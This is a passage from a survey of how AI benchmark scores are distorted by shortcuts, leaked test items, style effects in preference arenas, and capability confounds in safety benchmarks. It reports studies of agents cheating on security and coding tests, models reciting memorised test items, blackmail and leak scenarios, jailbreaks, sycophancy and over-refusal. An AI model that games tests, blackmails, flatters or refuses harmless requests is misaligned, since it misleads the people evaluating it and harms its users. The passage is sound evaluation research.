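| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which leave patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, "books" is correct in 60 of the 64 cases where it is an option. MMMU, which tests expert knowledge, has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from earlier training, though that knowledge could include leaked answers.

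An ordinary blind test can miss a shortcut that a model would learn from similar training data. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions in VSI-Bench's style, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent gain in spatial understanding did not require the video.

Deleting guessable questions helps, but it has drawbacks. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. The benefit of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. However, the benefit grew this much for only two models, and the deletions changed the mix of question types, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Designers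 can also avoid the problem from the start. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), hiding the image lowered scores on a new benchmark's basic questions by 34 to 61 points.

### Does a blind score show that the model used the clue?

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that success on part of an item shows that a clue exists, but not that models rely on it when they have the whole item. Suppose a model scores 95% on full questions and 55% when it sees only the options. It may still have worked out all 95% from the questions, so subtracting 55 from 95 could understate its ability. The options-only score is a poor choice for g because it shows only that the test gives weak evidence on the items the model can answer without the question.

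Choosing the right answer without seeing the question can also require skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) used 1,000 questions from each of three tests to evaluate 12 models. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly when it saw only the answer options. The researchers also classified 180 samples of written reasoning from three models. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original's meaning in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered wrongly.

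Someone who can reconstruct a science question from its four answer choices probably knows some science. But the researchers could not rule out that the models had memorized the questions. Written reasoning also does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, though the reasoning in this study passed three checks. In one of them, it usually mentioned obvious cues that the researchers had planted.

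*BenchMarker* (2026) also found that, when shown full items, models did much better than usual on those they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on those that the paper's own detection method classed as containing shortcuts. Removing every item that a model can answer from the options alone would therefore remove many easy but sound ones.

Evaluators can test whether a model uses a clue by editing the answer options so that the clue no longer points to the right one. One ARC question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. Showing the model the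 full question with each set of options would reveal whether it still depends on the clue when it can read the question. The average drop in accuracy over many such pairs would be a better estimate of g than the blind score, as long as the new options were no harder.

### Writing new items

The most direct test for leaked answers is to write new items that resemble the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for the school mathematics test GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems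 and 4.1 old ones.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. With about 1,200 problems in each set and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance, though a drop of 2 could be. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests that memorization caused part of the drop, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

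A model could memorize some answers and still be able to reason. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. A small drop also doesn't prove that the training data were clean, since a strong model may solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the leading models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed leaked problems from that model's data alone. The new problems may also be slightly easier, which would hide some of the inflation in the old scores.

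When the new items are as hard as the originals, the evaluator can remove the inflation by reporting the GSM1k score instead of the GSM8K score. If the difficulty differs, the drop partly measures that difference. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased HellaSwag items than on the originals, because the paraphrases were harder. It therefore subtracts a clean model's drop from each suspected model's drop.

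The study tested this correction on 74 versions of Llama 2 with known training histories. Training on the test items raised the corrected gap by 18.7 points on average, while training on legitimate practice material left it near zero. The method did not detect models that had trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly generated items did.

Differences in contamination among the 47 public models were mostly too small for the method to detect, so their rankings barely changed (correlation 0.997). One exception was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, with an excess of about 16 points on GSM8K. Because that excess is specific to one model and one test, it would have looked like arithmetic ability in a factor analysis.

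Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones show far more contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the right answers, although those questions were not in the prompt. The study then recalculated the scores, counting every recited item as wrong.

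| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash recited nearly all of the short programming problems in HumanEval, along with their reference solutions, and fell from first place to last after the adjustment. The recitation is strong evidence of a leak because the match had to cover the whole question and answer. In one case the model reproduced a typing error.

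The adjusted scores are too low as estimates of ability, however, because they treat every item a model recited as one it would have failed. Under this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash's GSM8K score falls from 91% to 17%. But the model recited 80.1% of the problems, so its 17.2 points came from the other 19.9%, on which it scored about 86%. If those remaining problems were typical and had not leaked, memorization added about 5 points to its score, rather than 74. Some of them may have leaked, since the check does not detect paraphrases or partial matches, and in that case 86% would be too high. A set of new problems would give a better estimate.

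### Leaks and loopholes in coding and agent tests

Coding agents work inside a computer environment that may contain the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that some issue descriptions in coding-agent benchmarks include the solution, and that some copies of the software included later changes that contained the fix. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that models scored "substantially worse" on SWE-Bench Pro after auditors removed leaked solutions and hidden grading information.

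How much an agent gains from a loophole depends on its behaviour as well as on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found that agents passed an average of 41.5% of a set of computer security exercises, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed 10 exercises and solved 2 of them honestly, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 and solved 8 honestly. Cheating inflated their scores by factors of 5 and 2.4, so no single correction would fix both. Without a record of how each agent worked, evaluators would mistake the extra passes for skill.

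For coding tasks, evaluators can alter familiar items instead of writing new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign that models are fitted to specific benchmarks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, as the HellaSwag paraphrases were, and the experiment had no clean model for comparison. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, and with 89 tasks that difference could easily be due to chance.

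Evidence from what the agents wrote does not have this problem. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. In normal attempts, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the counts are approximate, but information that specific is hard to explain without some exposure to the tests.

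Private tasks are one way to prevent leaks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses original tasks by experts and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for clues or faulty tests. New material doesn't remove every kind of familiarity. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) evaluated forecasting models on data newer than any of the models and still found signs that familiarity with similar data gave an advantage.

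### Giving every model the same practice

Training can prepare a model for a type of question without including any of the test's items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task, and they do not consider it malpractice. Developers may add question-and-answer material to the training data, or choose data by how much it improves benchmark scores. Because some developers do more of this than others, the researchers propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

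The researchers compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, with an equation that allows for training compute:

accuracy = guessing rate + slope × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × newer + residual

Here "newer" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the others, so θ is the later models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. All the models were then trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on both tests.

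A second experiment separated the effect of practice from that of leaked answers. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by the probability it gives to the text of each answer, and the newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats, so most of the lead probably came from practice with lettered options. Such practice raises scores on many tests, so researchers using factor analysis could easily mistake its effect for general ability.

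Giving models equal practice may also remove real differences in ability. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics, so the older models may have caught up partly in the ability itself. The disappearance of the GSM8K gap does not show whether this happened. The evidence for a format effect is stronger on MMLU, because scoring its questions without lettered options reduced the newer models' lead to less than a point, with no extra training.

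*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, with separate training for each benchmark. The average Kendall correlation between rankings on different benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so on average two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%. Some of the smaller dimensions on leaderboards may therefore reflect unequal preparation rather than separate abilities.

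Base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before the extra training tended to rank higher on benchmarks after it (an average correlation of 0.78). This suggests that the new rankings reflect something the models already had, and that the training doesn't merely make models alike. However, these models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Leading models are closer in scale, so they might still differ in several ways after equal training.

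The result can also depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on four collections of reasoning examples, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their proposed method needs only one solved example. After training on that example, the model practises on the benchmark's own questions without their answers and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

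In published results, several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. The lead almost disappeared when Wang and Heckel gave all of them this practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept an advantage, so the method does not remove every difference. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

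Scores after equal practice are useful to a company that plans to train a model further for its own work. The ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use a model as it is, because familiarity with the test's format is an advantage if the work has the same format. Some commercial developers make it hard for outsiders to train their models, but evaluators can still present the same questions to those models in several formats and see how much the scores change.

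## Can answer style be separated from quality in human preference rankings?

Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for travel advice or a cover letter, have no answer key, so evaluators often ask people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known ranking based on such votes is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Its operators have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena. Visitors type their own requests and vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. Their votes can depend on the length and formatting of the answers as well as on their substance. Analysts can count such features in each answer and include them in a regression as observed factors, much as Sharpe's style analysis used the returns on indexes.

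### From votes to strengths

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model allows for the opponent by giving each model a strength, β. The logit of A's chance of beating B, also called the log-odds, is the difference between their strengths:

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B)

This is the Rasch equation with a second model in place of the test item. Leaderboards usually multiply strengths by 400 / ln(10), or about 174, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

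Style control adds a term for each measured difference between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + Σₖ [γₖ × difference in style feature k]

The coefficient γ is the change in log-odds per unit of a feature, and it is the same for all models. Suppose A's strength is 0.3 higher than B's, and A's longer and more heavily formatted answers add another 0.2 to the log-odds. The log-odds are then 0.5, so A wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, of the votes. Without the style contribution, the log-odds are 0.3, A wins 57%, and its lead on the leaderboard shrinks from 87 points to 52.

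Because every model has its own strength term, the regression estimates γ mostly from battles in which a model wrote more or less than usual. The analyst then uses γ to correct for lasting differences in length between models. This correction can be wrong if a model's unusually short answers differ in other ways too. For example, some may be refusals, which voters could dislike whatever their length.

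### Style control on Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced the method. It measured length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted headings, lists and bold passages. It divided the difference between two answers on each measure by their combined total, so 20 extra tokens matter more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

| Features in the equation | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
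|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Based on the first coefficient, which is for length, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 56% of votes against it. The formatting coefficients are about two to four times as large when length is left out of the equation, presumably because long answers tend to have more lists and headings.

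Small models with long, neatly formatted answers fell the most in the rankings. Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Arena later added emoji counts and tone to its style correction, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". A good answer to that request is insulting, so correcting for tone can remove some of the credit a model earned for doing the task well.

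As of 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Compar:IA, a French government arena, turns style control on by default. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the setting makes a large difference there. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

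### Length control for automatic judges

Collecting votes is slow, so developers also use language models as judges. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The results depended heavily on answer length. When told to be concise, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers, and when told to be detailed, it won 64.3%.

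Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + request term

The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. The request term accounts for some requests being harder for a model than others. Setting the length term to zero gives a prediction of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the range of win rates for the concise and detailed versions narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%.

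The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena had no style control at the time, and its voters also favoured long answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the automatic judge favoured length more than the voters did, but it is not evidence that the voters were wrong to favour it.

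Length control can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. Even ordinary length instructions could move one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). Length control is still in use, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports results with the version built into a newer benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2.

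### Advantages that style terms cannot remove

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains from luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. If N equally good versions each receive a rating with the same standard error, then

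expected gain from picking the highest = standard error × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

The highest score among identical versions is expected to exceed their true score by 0.56 standard errors for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would be overrated by about 20 points.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can discard the lower score still gets a higher rank from that noise.

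The more serious disagreement is over the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that such figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

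Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a version's real appeal to voters. LMArena welcomes the ranking's use in helping developers find their best model. However, the version that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes, or the one that the public can use. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Controlling for tone and emojis lowered that model's rank, but its estimated strength would still include any appeal that the controls did not measure.

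Developers also had unequal access to data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an automatic judge, so the experiment shows that training on requests like Arena's can raise a score considerably, but not that the gain would be as large among human voters. If such training also raised scores on Arena itself, the gain would mostly appear as strength, because none of the style terms measures familiarity with the requests.

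Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### When style is part of quality

If longer answers also contain more useful detail, the regression cannot tell which of the two voters liked:

estimated γ ≈ effect of length itself + value of the content that usually comes with it

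In the example above, suppose that half of the 0.2 style contribution comes from useful detail. A's advantage in substance is then 0.4, and its win rate should be 60% once the effect of mere length is removed. Style control would give 57%, because it also removes the effect of the useful detail.

Zilinskas and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. Formatting, length and language together moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking. If these features only misled voters, removing their influence should bring the ranking closer to those from tests that don't involve votes. The table shows rank correlations with three such tests.

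| Measure | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting removed | Formatting, length and language removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

Removing the influence of formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures in the study. None of the declines was statistically clear, and a mathematics test covers little of what people want from a chatbot. Still, the results do not support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures capability better. They also cannot show that the largest changes on the live site were justified, because GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium had no matching score on the Epoch index.

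The same votes suggest that the usual controls miss some effects of style. Answers with more varied vocabulary, measured by the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, did better. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold type and 8.3% for length. LMSYS's original four features did not include vocabulary, so its effect would largely have remained in the models' estimated strengths. But varied vocabulary can also come from precise technical terms. Controlling for it might remove a bias or remove credit for expertise, and the votes aren't enough to tell which.

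The value of a style feature also depends on the type of request. Responses with code blocks had 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests, though Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests roughly, by keyword. A single coefficient for all requests was close to zero, so it would miss both effects.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that also adjusts for loading time. Slower answers tended to win more often, perhaps because users took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 4th and its reasoning version from 2nd to 7th. But on difficult requests, reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones. When extra reasoning improves an answer but also delays it, adjusting for the delay removes part of the improvement from the model's score.

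Some people want more detail than others. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was among the features that carried the most weight in people's ratings, but it carried less for participants who had more often asked for shorter answers in other conversations. For people who like detail, a length-adjusted ranking would discard something they value. In medicine, however, people's preferences may be a poor guide to quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer, and that stronger preference was associated with lower scores on safety-critical criteria.

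### Changing the length of an answer

All this evidence comes from answers as the models wrote them. An experiment could change an answer's style while keeping its content the same. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came fairly close to separating style from quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers made 300 new judgments on pairs they had seen before, now with the longer versions. The excellent documents' win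 rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The Bradley-Terry equation can split this result if the follow-up reversed the contribution of length and changed nothing else. The log-odds were 0.86 before and −0.25 after:

quality = (0.86 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.30

length = (0.86 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.56

Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation in percentage points and estimate that excellent documents would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length (confidence interval about 51% to 63%). By this estimate, length accounted for roughly two thirds of the original advantage, even among experts.

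But a longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of better analysis from a bias towards length. Shortening answers can also change their content. When *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cut training answers to a target length, the cuts also removed clarifying questions and qualifications.

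Formatting would be easier to change by itself, since an evaluator can remove bold type and headings without changing the words. That experiment could show whether formatting affects votes, but an effect would not mean that formatting is a bias. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember what they were learning. A company would therefore have reason to count good formatting in a model's favour if its customers will read the answers on a screen, but not if it passes the answers to another program that ignores bold type.

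## What do safety benchmarks measure once general capability is accounted for?

Researchers also use preference rankings such as Chatbot Arena to test alignment, or how well a system does what its operators intend. But people tend to prefer more capable models, so a higher rank may reflect ability rather than alignment. The same doubt applies to tests of other safety properties, such as truthfulness or lack of bias. A developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise, and advertise this as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and measures which safety benchmarks are open to it.

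### Correlating safety scores with capability

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They used each model's position on the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and computed its rank correlation with the capability score. They count correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average.

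| Property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowing moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) | three attack methods | −0.28 to −0.43 |
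| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. The name of a property was a poor guide to which ones. Calibration, for example, means that a model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the sum of two averages over the model's answers:

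Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of [accuracy × (1 − accuracy)]

The Brier score, where lower is better, adds the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy to the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Accuracy here is the share of right answers among those given with the same confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 95% of the time. The first model is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24, which is worse than the 0.05 of the second, slightly miscalibrated model. Ren and colleagues recommend measures that exclude capability by design, as calibration error does, because researchers tend to ignore advice to correct for capability afterwards.

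WMDP shows why subtracting capability can be a mistake. The test counts wrong answers as safe, so capable models almost inevitably do badly. Subtracting capability would give a residual of zero to a strong model that knew as much about weapons as its general knowledge predicts. That is the right result for checking whether the developer removed dangerous knowledge, but it would badly mislead someone asking how much the model could help an attacker.

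### Did capability or safety training raise the scores?

Newer models are usually more capable than older ones and have often had more safety training. Safety scores could therefore rise with capability even if neither affected the other. A benchmark might then measure the results of safety training accurately and still correlate with capability, and subtracting capability would remove some of what the benchmark was meant to detect. The correlation also depends on which models are included. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change to its questions.

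Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation means a benchmark "likely measures capabilities", but a correlation alone cannot show this. They do recommend recomputing the correlations as training techniques change, and they add that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good. Their main advice is that safety researchers should work on problems that will persist as models grow. This advice also depends on what causes the correlation. If truthfulness improved only because developers kept working on it, it would stop improving once they moved on to other problems.

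Base models have not yet been fine-tuned, which is when most safety training happens, so they offer a partial check on whether that training explains the correlations with capability. Among 27 base models, capability still had a correlation of 0.70 with TruthfulQA and −0.66 with sycophancy, so later safety training is unlikely to be the main explanation for those two results. This check is less informative about refusal, which developers mostly teach during fine-tuning.

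### What remains after subtracting capability

If safety were a single property separate from capability, the benchmarks with low capability correlations should correlate with one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) checked this with Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of these benchmarks had very low correlations with each other, with the exception of the three jailbreak tests.

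A more direct way to compare two safety tests is to subtract capability from both and correlate the residuals. The result is a partial correlation:

partial r(x, y) = [r(x, y) − r(x, c) × r(y, c)] / √[(1 − r(x, c)²) × (1 − r(y, c)²)]

If two tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.5 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.02, so capability accounts for nearly all of their agreement.

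Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied this method to ranks, using the average of MMLU and GPQA scores to measure capability. One of their tests was AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps. After the adjustment, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, though the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). They correlated at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test measure compliance with harmful requests, so the adjusted scores seem to reflect a tendency to comply rather than safety in general. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe, which can make an incompetent agent look well behaved.

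Capability had no consistent relation to safety. In the original group of 21 models, more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour), but the correlation was only −0.16 in a larger group of 40. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their safety scores. Correlations from small groups of models are especially unreliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising harmless behaviour (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

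Differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' adjusted ranks for blackmail and leaks, and more than half for jailbreaks. This suggests that the residuals partly reflect developers' choices, although each developer had only a few models, and MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that matter for agents.

Residuals can also reflect how a test is marked. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often had correlations near or below zero with each other. Benchmarks with the same answer and marking format tended to agree, and a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A common factor in several tests marked by language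 models might therefore reflect the judge models' marking tendencies.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. How models rank on BBQ is therefore poor evidence about their bias unless the analyst first accounts for reasoning.

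### Refusal and over-refusal

A model can get a perfect score on a refusal test by refusing everything. Tests of judgement have a similar weakness. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, models read records of agents' actions and label each one safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If π is the share of unsafe records, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

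F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.69

This was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Researchers therefore also test for over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses both kinds of test together, using 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,067 usable items. The researchers first fitted a two-parameter item response equation to each benchmark separately, which gave each model one ability estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the eight estimates for the 134 models with complete data, allowing the factors to correlate.

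One factor accounted for 47% of the variance, two for 69% and three for 77%. The paper describes the three as follows.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The factor names are loose descriptions. Do-Not-Answer, for instance, consists of harmful requests but belongs to the truthfulness factor. The third factor is uncertain, and the paper treats only the existence of at least two dimensions as robust. The analysis also did not subtract general capability. TruthfulQA scores followed capability closely in Ren and colleagues' data, so the truthfulness factor may partly measure general capability.

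The trade-off within the first factor is clearer. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and each correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Desai and colleagues found the same inverse relation in their own data. But the relation is far from perfect, so some models manage the trade-off better than others.

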